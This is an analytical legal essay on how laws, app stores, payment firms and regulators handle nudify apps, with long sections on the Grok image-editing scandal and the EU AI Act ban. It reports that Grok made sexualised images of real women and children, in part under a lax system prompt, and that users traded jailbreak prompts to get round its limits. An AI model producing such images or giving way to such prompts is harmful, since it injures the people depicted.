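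Cox kept serving customers after thousands of notices and still won, because knowledge alone was not enough for liability under copyright law. Under AB 621, continuing service after a notice comes close to being a violation in itself. Because legislators passed it, the law also avoids Justice Jackson's objection to courts inventing safety duties for an industry.

TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill because it did not define who "provides a service". TechNet warned that electric utilities, landlords and perhaps even cleaning contractors could be liable, and that an anonymous phone call might count as notice. The final text rules out anonymous calls by requiring named senders and a designated channel. It also exempts internet providers that merely carry traffic, but it doesn't exclude electric utilities. TechNet also wanted only prosecutors, not victims, to be able to sue suppliers,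 because otherwise a supplier might have to pay for harm that the nudify service had caused. The concern is reasonable for companies with a minor role, though any company can avoid the presumption by cutting off the service within a month.

The "primary purpose" test gives general tools a good deal of protection, and the apps that cause the most trouble in app stores look like general tools. If most people use a face-swap app for jokes, it is not a deepfake pornography service, so neither the presumption nor the ban on relying on a disclaimer applies. The law also doesn't cover bikini pictures, because it defines nudity narrowly.

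### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

In July 2026 Chiu used the new law against the two app stores. His letters named 13 apps, eight in the App Store and five on Google Play, most of them advertised as face-swapping tools. According to TechSpot, he argued that both companies were "aiding and abetting" sales of unlawful fake nudes because they carried the apps, handled customers' payments and kept a commission. Chiu said the companies had probably earned millions of dollars in fees from the apps.

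Chiu demanded that Apple and Google remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers and regularly check for replacements. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply, two fewer than AB 621 allows. Penalties could be at least $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't say what counts as one violation, and the total would be much larger if each image counted rather than each app.

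Chiu emphasizes payments for a legal reason, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). Courts have often applied Section 230 to app stores as distributors of other people's software, and AB 621 does not apply to anything Section 230 protects. Taking a commission on each sale looks less like publishing than distributing an app does. A store could reply that it processes payments the same way for every app, as part of running a store.

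To win, the city would also have to show that these were deepfake pornography services and not face-swap apps that some people misused. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* describes some evidence of this. One app with more than a million downloads displayed image styles such as "bikini queen curvy" on its website. Another app's homepage advertised "free and uncensored" videos. The city's case would be much weaker against an app that lacked a filter but had no such advertising.

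In its letters, the city also argued that the companies had been "on notice" for almost a year, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The notice was probably a letter that state attorneys general sent the companies in August 2025. The city cited the Tech Transparency Project's reports from January and April as well.

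Google said it had removed all five apps identified in its store, suspended hundreds of others with nudification features and restricted searches for terms such as "nudify". Apple removed three apps, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their apps or have them removed. In its statement, Apple didn't say what it had done about the eighth app. It said that its guidelines had always prohibited such apps and that developers must have a way to filter objectionable content.

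That reply relies on a usage restriction, but one backed by more enforcement than a nudify site's consent rule. Apple rejects apps and closes accounts, much as Cox warned and suspended its subscribers. But many of the known removals followed a list supplied by someone outside the company.

In October 2026 Apple changed its guidelines to ban nudify apps explicitly, including those disguised as ordinary photo editors. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), a campaigner at UltraViolet Action, a feminist group that wants attorneys general to act against the stores, says this may be "empty talk" because Apple's existing policies already prohibited the apps. The change may be more useful than she allows, because reviewers are now supposed to look for hidden functions as well as an app's stated purpose. But Sherman also cites a WIRED investigation, published in early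 November, that found more than 400 apps people could use to make deepfakes, so such apps were evidently still in the stores a few weeks after the change.

### Card networks and disguised sales

The August 2025 letter went to the card networks Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and to PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. The State Attorneys General (2025) asked how the companies identified sellers of deepfake tools and stopped them from taking payments, "if at all". They noted that such sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their webpages, and wanted the companies to look for these sellers instead of waiting for reports. Forty-seven attorneys general signed the letter, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025). A similar letter went to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about their search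 engines.

Mastercard told Payments Dive that it has "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigates when it sees or learns of specific instances. The other five companies did not immediately comment. The letter contained no deadline or threat. It also named no nudify service that a company could cut off, so a letter like it would not start AB 621's 30-day clock. But it made it harder for the companies to say later that they did not know about the problem.

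These sellers are hard to find. A card network usually deals with banks, which deal with payment processors, which sign up the merchants. Like an app store, a processor starts from what the merchant says it sells. In February 2024 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that a network of services including ClothOff disguised its payments by sending customers through the websites of seemingly unrelated businesses. To the processor, such a sale looks like an ordinary purchase from another shop. The attorneys general cited this investigation as a case where some payment companies had acted.

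Cutting off payments can still hurt a service that has no other good way to get paid, as happened to several sellers of denial-of-service attacks. Nudify sites are better prepared, since most of those Gibson and colleagues examined already took cryptocurrency. Apps in the official stores are more vulnerable because they depend on Apple or Google for both distribution and in-app payments.

### Steam, itch.io and lawful speech

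Many people who dislike nudify services also don't want payment companies deciding what others may buy. A 2025 dispute over video games gave them good reason to worry. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, Valve removed some adult games from its game store, Steam, and added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks.

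About a week later itch.io, a smaller store for independent games, hid all its adult games from search and browsing while it reviewed them. This included lawful games about sex as well as the ones the campaigners had complained about. The store later made free adult games visible again, but developers who charged for theirs had to wait.

Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage the brand. Game developers therefore could not easily tell who had made the decision or where to appeal.

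Brand damage is a bad test for speech because a lawful work can embarrass a bank. Payment companies also have little reason to be careful about which sellers they refuse, since refusing a small one costs them almost nothing in fees, while keeping a controversial one can bring bad publicity and, under AB 621, penalties. Civitai's users similarly lost harmless portraits because of the site's card problems.

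Nudify services differ from games with fictional characters because they involve real people whom the law protects. AB 621 also gives a payment company a legal definition to apply and evidence to read, which is better than a vague rule about its reputation. But it includes no hearing for the accused service and no penalty for a mistaken notice, so a cautious company will probably cut off some lawful businesses. The objection strongly supports giving sellers reasons for a cutoff and a way to appeal, but it is a weak argument for letting a site that promises to undress anybody keep its card account.

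App stores can make the same kind of mistake. Hoodline (2026) reports that a chatbot start-up sued Apple in April for removing several of its apps and withholding more than $500,000 in revenue. The start-up says Apple's reviewers gave it only vague feedback beforehand. These are allegations, and Apple may have had good grounds, but a developer can't fix an app without knowing which rule it broke.

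### Sign-in buttons and hosting

In August 2024 WIRED found that 16 of the largest nudify sites let visitors open accounts using existing logins from companies including Google, Apple and Discord. These sign-in systems save the operator work, and a familiar logo makes a dubious site look safer. Apple and Discord said they had cut off the developers after WIRED contacted the two companies.

Google's sign-in button remained common on nudify sites. Indicator analysed 85 of them in July 2025 and found that 54 used Google's sign-in system and 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare. Both kinds of supplier could fall within AB 621 if a victim or prosecutor sent them the required evidence. A sign-in provider can disable its button on one site, and a host can close one site's account, without affecting other sites. But a site that loses its host can move to another, perhaps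 in a country where Californian law matters less.

### Advertising on Meta

Meta says it reviews every advertisement before running it, but TechSpot reports that more than 8,000 advertisements for CrushAI appeared on Facebook and Instagram within two weeks. In its Hong Kong lawsuit, Meta blamed the advertiser.

San Francisco's city attorney puts more of the blame on Meta in a letter titled *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026). The letter cites a Tech Transparency Project report that identified 332 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of these, 298 directed people to AI image or video generators, and 182 led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them in sex videos. Chiu's office independently reviewed many of the advertisements.

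Complaints did not reliably get the advertisements removed. The researchers reported 129 that were still running, and Meta took at least a week to review the reports. It answered that 73 of them did not break its standards. Meta sometimes removed one advertisement but approved an identical one, although it has described technology for detecting identical images. After an earlier report, Meta had said that many of the advertisements predated its newest detection system, but the researchers then found hundreds more that had run since that report.

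Chiu asked Meta to explain within 28 days how the advertisements had passed review and how it deals with repeat offenders. He also asked it to test its systems periodically and publish the results. Such results would be useful from any gatekeeper, since outsiders can count the advertisements and apps that get through but not those that a company blocks.

### Pressure from legislators and the European Commission

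Other officials have mostly asked questions so far. Senator Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online* announced inquiries to Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and X about nudify apps and their advertising. In November 2026 US lawmakers warned Apple and other companies to crack down on the apps or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

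On 2 December the European Commission sent formal requests for information to the App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that regulates online platforms. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Because the Commission is asking about a company's whole system for managing risk, it does not need to prove that Apple knowingly helped a particular app. A request is an early step and does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

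The hardest case for the app stores was X, a much larger developer. In January 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* called on both stores to remove X and Grok after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. A coalition of women's and advocacy groups made the same demand. Apple says its ban on nudify apps applies to all developers, but both stores kept X and Grok while removing dozens of smaller apps that month. They may have preferred to let X fix the problem, since removing a social network would also have cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

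In May, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 groups asking state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over nudify apps. In the Tech Transparency Project's tests that spring, Grok's own app had improved and refused to undress women in uploaded photos. But Uncensored AI, another app in the App Store, sent its users' photos to Grok's developer, xAI, and returned a topless picture. The app's developer in Tokyo said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings.

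## Grok: a general product whose rules forbade what it did, December 2025–November 2026

Grok is harder to classify than an undressing app because it is a general chatbot that answers questions, writes code, searches the internet and makes images. People can use it in its own app, on its website or inside X, Elon Musk's social network. Its developer, xAI, prohibited sexual images of real people, but at the end of 2025 users began making them with Grok in huge numbers, and X displayed the results in public. xAI later became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket business, and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, so the newer lawsuits also name SpaceX.

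### From "Spicy" mode to the reply box

xAI released Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, in August 2025. It had a "Spicy" mode that turned AI-generated images into sexualised video clips, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups asked for an investigation that month, so xAI had a public warning well before the worst of the abuse.

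xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, and X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. These rules left room for Spicy mode, because the adults in the clips could be imaginary. Musk drew the same line on 14 January 2026, in a post reproduced by Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. With adult content switched on, he wrote, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films.

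xAI's instructions to Grok were looser than its rules for users. A chatbot's developer writes such instructions in a system prompt, which guides the model's behaviour in every conversation. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that xAI, in its published instructions, told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Assuming good intent is sensible for most questions, since a nurse or a novelist has good reasons to ask about unpleasant things. But when a user asks to undress a woman in a photo, it means presuming that she consented, without the user even having to say so.

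In December 2025, according to Virginia, xAI made image generation and editing available to all Grok users. On X, a user could reply to somebody else's photo, tag the @grok account and describe the change he wanted. The photo and the audience were already on X, whereas a nudify site's customer has to find a photo, upload it and then send the result to other people.

Putting the editor inside X also made xAI's rule easier to apply. Software that draws a person from a written description may be unable to detect whether that person exists, but a photo in somebody's post usually shows a real one. xAI could have refused every request to undress someone in such a photo, without investigating consent. This would have blocked some edits of artificial portraits, which seems a small drawback.

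A woman in South Carolina posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January 2026. The next day, according to court filings described by KQED, she found that Grok had used the photo to generate an image of her and posted that image publicly. She reported the image to X to try to get it taken down.

On 9 January, as the backlash grew, xAI stopped non-paying users on X from generating or editing images. Virginia says in its lawsuit that this did not end the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall may have reduced abuse somewhat, since casual users drop out and people are more cautious when a company has their card details. But it limited who could make images without limiting what the images showed, which is an odd first response from a company that considers such images intolerable.

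Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans on Grok over the next two days. On 14 January, X's Safety account said that technical measures now prevented the @Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate of the abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online harm. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had generated, and estimated that people had used Grok to create and post about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

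Sampling error has little effect on the larger number, which corresponds to about 65% of the images. A random sample of 20,000 will normally estimate such a share to within a percentage point. The figure for children must be based on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could easily be several thousand higher or lower.

Definitions affect these estimates more than chance does. The researchers had to decide which images were sexualised and which people looked like children, and stricter or looser definitions would have changed both totals. The 3 million shouldn't be read as a count of victims, because some images may show imaginary adults, whom xAI allowed, or people who had agreed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This goes further than the study,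 which estimated how many images appeared to show children and did not set a minimum. But even a tenth of that estimate would be a severe failure for a company with a zero-tolerance policy.

Oregon's Department of Justice also cites the study's finding that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children the group identified were still publicly accessible in posts on X a week or more later. That is probably only about 30 images, but it is better evidence of how X treated its own rule than the 3 million figure, because X was hosting these images and could delete them.

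Oregon also relies on reports that xAI and X sent to the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for suspected child exploitation. These reports rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase is ambiguous, since a company that searches harder for abuse will also report more of it. Oregon's figures on the quality of the reports look worse for xAI. Of the more than 135,000 reports the company had submitted since the start of 2025, fewer than 13,500 initially gave investigators enough information to act on.

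### The terms as a defence

The company responded on 23 November 2026, the day Oregon and Virginia sued. It blamed users, saying they had knowingly broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it had promptly tightened its protections, that automated classifiers now check every prompt and finished image, and that it takes action against offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

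The statement conflates users who broke the rules with users who circumvented Grok's limits. Anyone who asked for a fake nude of a real woman broke the rules, even if Grok readily complied, but users needed to circumvent the limits only if a plain request would have failed. Virginia's lawsuit partly supports the company, because the state alleges that people openly traded "jailbreak" prompts for getting around those limits. The state also alleges that the company did not deal with them promptly.

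But many users apparently did not need a jailbreak. Vergnolle describes them altering photos of real people with "simple text prompts". If about two-thirds of the images were sexualised, a small group of skilled evaders probably did not make them all, even excluding those that xAI permitted.

xAI's account of its classifiers describes its safeguards as they stood in November, nearly eleven months after the surge. The statement doesn't include the number of accounts closed or any dates. Cox could describe a sequence of warnings and suspensions and say how much of the identified piracy had stopped. If xAI has similar records, they would help it much more than its terms do.

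Officials have taken the user's part into account. Early in 2026, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they recognised that other AI platforms had similar problems and that "bad actors" were involved, but thought Grok "merits special attention" because it made such images available at "the click of a button". The Washington State Attorney General's Office acknowledged that xAI's new limits appeared to have reduced the volume of these images. That is to xAI's credit, but it also suggests that the company could have done so earlier.

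### The terms as a way to choose the court

Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of her, and asked the court to prohibit more. The case soon moved from state to federal court. xAI sued St. Clair in federal court in northern Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring any dispute there.

A nudify site's terms don't bind a woman who has never visited the site. But many of Grok's victims had accounts on X, which is how their photos came to be there, and so had accepted a contract that may include a clause about where to sue. St. Clair can answer that a stranger's request harmed her, not her own use of the service, and that the same thing could have happened to someone who had never accepted any terms.

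A clause like this can matter a great deal to a victim with little money, who may have to find a lawyer in a distant state and argue about the contract before any judge considers the images. It doesn't excuse the images or settle who is responsible for them.

Other victims sued in federal court in San Jose, California. The class action *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) began in January, and three plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026) in March. KQED reports that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the federal civil suit during related criminal proceedings. Such a pause can be reasonable because evidence in a civil case can interfere with a prosecution, but it would also leave the plaintiffs waiting for an answer about xAI's design while the courts dealt with individual users.

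### The terms as a claim against a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms by using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, and that he designed his prompts to get around its safeguards. It is seeking damages and a permanent ban on his use of its services. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI developer against a customer over material its system generated.

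Henderson and Lemley could find no developer that had gone to court to enforce a usage restriction, so the suit gives xAI an example of enforcement that the developers of open image models lacked. The suit is also consistent with the company's defence, because if Harwood really had to engineer his prompts, Grok had some working safeguards when he used it.

One lawsuit is little enforcement against an estimated 3 million images, though. The police had already arrested Harwood, and xAI does not need a judge's permission to close an account. A claim for breach of contract also concerns the harm to xAI, so any damages would go to the company rather than to the children in the images. A suit against one of the many people who made fake nudes publicly on X would be stronger evidence that xAI took its rule seriously.

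Stanciuc notes that xAI was arguing the other side of the same question in several courts, including the High Court in London, where a claimant wants to hold the developer responsible for what its users make.

### A defective design or a public nuisance

In her complaint, St. Clair calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed". Like the teenager suing ClothOff, she relies on product liability, so the company's rules matter much less. A saw with no guard is dangerous even if the manual warns people to keep their fingers away from the blade, at least if a guard would have been practical.

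Evidence of a practical alternative is therefore important, and there seems to be plenty of it. Virginia says most major AI developers designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images. xAI itself added limits within weeks. American courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof that the original design was defective, but they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

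xAI's best argument on design is probably that a strict filter has costs. It would block some swimwear advertisements, medical pictures and art, and Musk evidently wanted a product that permitted more than its rivals did. This is a fair argument about images of imaginary adults. It is a poor one about a stranger's holiday photo, where the lawful uses that a filter would prevent are few.

St. Clair also calls Grok a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The classic examples are blocked roads and polluted rivers. The theory fits the case well in one respect, because anyone who posted a photo on X faced the same risk. But a fake nude mainly injures the person it depicts, and a court may consider that a private wrong no matter how many people suffer it.

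Both theories have to overcome Section 230, which gives immunity only for other people's content. St. Clair argues that it doesn't apply because whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation".

### How an unenforced rule becomes a deceptive claim

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* says that millions of Virginians with X accounts "were misled by the company’s false reassurances" about the safety of their data and images. A victim's X account might oblige her to sue in Texas, but it also makes her a consumer to whom the company made promises, and a state attorney general has not agreed to xAI's terms.

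"You may not make sexual images of real people" is an instruction to users, so it does not become false when people break it. It starts to work as a factual claim when the company offers it to the public as a reason to feel safe. "Zero tolerance" describes how X itself responds to abuse, and an announcement that technical measures prevent certain edits describes what the software does. Either statement could be untrue, and someone could rely on either in deciding whether to post a photo of her daughter.

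If the company's claim about its safeguards is untrue, the state doesn't need to prove that the company wanted the abuse or knowingly helped a particular user. It makes little difference that a user typed the request, because the company made the claim. The state can even use the terms of service to show that the company knew what protection the public expected.

Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they deliberately concealed risks. It specifically calls their January 2026 statements "false, deceptive or misleading". The company's lawyers could point out that the 14 January announcement covered only the @Grok account on X, so it might have been accurate even if the separate app still made such images. But under consumer law, courts usually judge a statement by the impression it leaves on ordinary people, and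 many of them would have taken the announcement to mean that Grok no longer undressed anyone.

The company's other statements make its assurances look worse. Virginia notes that xAI marketed Grok from the start as a tool that would "answer spicy questions" other AI systems rejected. SpaceX was also more candid with investors. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company warned them that features such as Spicy mode could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could arise from complaints about sexualised images. None of this proves deception, because a company can sincerely forbid fake nudes and still expect lawsuits. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia also treats the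 promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew about the potential for abuse, which seems a weak inference.

Baltimore had made a similar claim in March 2026, in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), the city objects that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people. Developers usually call a product general-purpose to defend it, but Baltimore uses that description as part of its case, since everyday people would not expect such a tool to make sexual images of children.

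One weakness of the deception theory is that no safeguard works every time, so if every failure made a rule deceptive, every company with a policy against abuse would be guilty of deception. "Zero tolerance" might also be too vague to count as a promise, or might mean only that X acts against abuse when it finds it. Companies could also respond to the theory by promising less. A developer that published no rules and advertised no safeguards would have made no false claims about them, but its product would be no safer.

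The states have to answer that Grok's safeguards failed more than occasionally. The estimated number of images, the slow removals and the instructions in the system prompt all support this, but the companies can still challenge each of them in court. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the filing, according to Popular AI. This suggests that the safeguards had some effect by then, so the state will have to specify which assurance was false on which date.

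### Why Oregon also attacks the launch

Oregon makes the same complaint about false assurances, but it adds two claims that don't depend on how the assurances were worded. The first is that the companies failed to disclose known and significant defects when people received the product. The second is that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" trade practice, roughly one so unfair that the law should not tolerate it.

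These claims apply even to a developer that promises nothing, and they do more for people who don't use X. If a woman has never had an X account and a classmate uploads her photo to Grok, she has read no assurances, so nobody has misled her. xAI endangered her by releasing the editor as it was.

Oregon lists the protections that it considers standard in the industry and missing from Grok. Before release, it says, xAI should have done adequate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The company should also have filtered prompts and images, commissioned independent evaluations and watched for the methods people used to get around its limits. xAI says that it has filters, so the court will have to decide what was adequate in December 2025. It can compare Grok with rival products and consider what testers would have found.

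A former employee may have relevant evidence. In *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly warned the company that its neglect of safety, particularly with Grok, virtually guaranteed unlawful acts. His warnings ranged from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction, so they would help Oregon more if some were specifically about image editing.

Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield says the company treated the missing safeguards as "a feature, not a bug" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Oregon may not need to fully prove this allegation about motive. For much of its case, it would only need to show that the company knew of the defects and released the product anyway.

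Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, ten times Virginia's maximum. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, and both states want the companies to give up any money they made from violations. The allegations in both cases were unresolved in early December 2026.

A 2025 ruling may help Virginia. The Richmond court where the state filed its Grok suit refused to dismiss its suit against TikTok under the same consumer law and held that Section 230 did not bar it, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. The judge in the Grok case could disagree, but SpaceX will have a harder time than TikTok arguing that the content is someone else's, because TikTok mostly shows videos made by its users and Grok's images come from SpaceX's own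 model.

### What regulators have decided

Governments investigated Grok quickly but have reached few public conclusions. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged American authorities in early January to treat the images as the result of "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation later that month.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X after reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Ofcom was still publishing updates on the inquiry in October, alongside its separate work on how X handles hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026).

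The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The case therefore centres on the decision to add the editor. X would need to show how it assessed the risks before the launch and what it did in response, and pointing to a clause in its terms would be a very weak answer. Vergnolle, who argues that this framework should have helped to prevent the scandal, still described the investigation in December 2026 as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules.

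The temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia came much sooner. They probably put more immediate pressure on xAI than any investigation, but they also blocked people who used Grok for homework or programming.

### A general product and its worst feature

The tests that apply to a nudify site mostly do not apply to Grok. Its makers did not design it solely to make fake nudes, and making them is not its primary purpose under a law like California's AB 621. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March 2026, according to SpaceX filings cited by Oregon. A court applying the rule in the Cox case would easily find substantial lawful uses.

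A court could reach a different view if it looked at the image editor alone. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the images Grok generated in those eleven days were sexualised, which is a bad record for a general picture tool. But those days were the height of a craze, and the share might have been far lower in an ordinary week. The editor could also have blocked these requests and remained useful, whereas a nudify site has no other service to offer.

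That difference matters most for the remedy. San Francisco could ask for Briver's sites to close, because hardly anyone would lose a lawful service. Closing Grok would do a lot of unnecessary damage, and an order banning any system "capable of" making a fake nude could repeat the overreach of the FTC's order against Rytr. Oregon and Virginia can ask for a narrower order, such as one requiring that Grok refuse to sexualise people in uploaded photos and that outsiders test whether it refuses. The tests would have to cover the app, the website and X, since the January limits left gaps between them.

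## Laws that test safeguards: the EU ban and national bans, 2026

Since 2 December 2026, companies that offer image generators in the EU have needed working safeguards against fake nudes, even if their terms of service forbid such images. The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Minnesota and Britain also passed laws against nudification tools in 2026, but those laws use quite different tests.

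### What the ban covers

The first EU ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexual activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the making of the material. For example, a woman who let a friend photograph her on a beach has not consented to his turning the photo into a nude.

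Much of the detail is in recital 12. Recitals are numbered explanations that come before the articles, and they guide courts but do not create duties. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A fake picture of a stranger in a bikini therefore falls outside the ban, as it does under California's AB 621. The ban also doesn't cover pictures of imaginary adults, cartoonish bodies or medical simulations that a patient has agreed to. It does cover a realistic nude in an absurd setting, such as a politician on the moon.

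People may also retouch existing intimate pictures. Changing the background or contrast is not "manipulation" under the ban, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

The ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent exception and covers wholly synthetic images. It does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as for police work. The defence also matters to honest developers, who can hardly show that a filter blocks such images without trying to make some. According to Recital 13, the defence can cover such testing, but developers still have to check each country's law.

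### The two ways a provider breaks the ban

Under the AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The Act bases intended purpose on the provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a provider cannot settle the question by writing a respectable purpose into its terms.

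A provider with an innocent purpose can also break the ban if its system meets two conditions. The system's design, training or functions must make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. It must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

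The EU's second test does not require proof that the provider intended the abuse. In the Grokster case, a missing filter only reinforced other evidence of intent, but under this test it is most of what must be proved.

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and "usage restrictions". A clause in the terms is therefore one of the listed measures, but the measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. A provider relying on its terms alone would need evidence that fewer people made fake nudes because of them. The terms are more useful in support of other safeguards, such as account bans.

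In its February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's original prohibitions, the European Commission already expected providers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Those guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the prohibitions mean. The 2026 amendment made these safeguards part of the legal test, at least for intimate images and child abuse material.

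### Users and fines

The regulation has a separate rule for deployers, those who use an AI system. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for shoe advertisements therefore does not break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

However, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A freelancer who sells fake nudes is a deployer, but a teenager who makes one of a classmate at home probably isn't, though national criminal law may apply to him. In such private cases, the EU ban applies mainly to the company that supplied the tool, which nearly reverses the usual argument that the user should be held responsible.

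The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The lower cap presumably exists to protect honest start-ups, but it also protects nudify operators. Indicator estimates that 85 sites make up to $36 million a year, an average of up to about $420,000 each. The maximum fine on that revenue would be about $30,000, less than a site makes in a month. An order to withdraw from the EU market would hurt such an operator much more than the fine.

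### Three products under the test

A nudify site with a consent checkbox would almost certainly break the ban. Its operator could argue that the site's intended purpose is to make nudes of people who have agreed, which is lawful. But under Recital 12, a system meant for intimate images should have means for the "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A checkbox provides neither, and a slogan promising nudes of "anybody" would also count against the operator. The site would probably fail the second test as well, since nothing stops a customer from uploading a stranger's photo.

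Under the same passage, an operator would have a serious argument that its service was lawful if it matched each face to an identity document and recorded the person's agreement to the particular image. The operator would also have to protect those documents under data protection law.

A general photo editor that refuses to undress people, but whose refusals users sometimes evade, is harder to judge. The outcome is hardly "reproducible" if one strange request gets through and nobody can repeat it. But if a phrase posted on a forum works on most photos, the outcome is reproducible, and typing a phrase is not a technical modification. The provider could still defend itself by showing that its safeguards were as good as the best available and that it blocked the phrase soon after learning of it. Records of test results, user reports and the dates of corrections would be important evidence.

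A quick correction doesn't excuse the earlier lack of an adequate safeguard. The same-day fix to AI Dress Up would satisfy the duty to correct misuse, but the app's original blur would not have been adequate prevention because anyone could remove it with one tap.

An open-weight model with a restrictive licence is the hardest of the three to judge. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which usually adds other software such as an interface, so a developer that publishes only the trained parameters could argue that it has not put a forbidden system on the market. But recital 12's discussion of reasonable corrections mentions open-source releases, so legislators evidently expected the ban to apply to some of them. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

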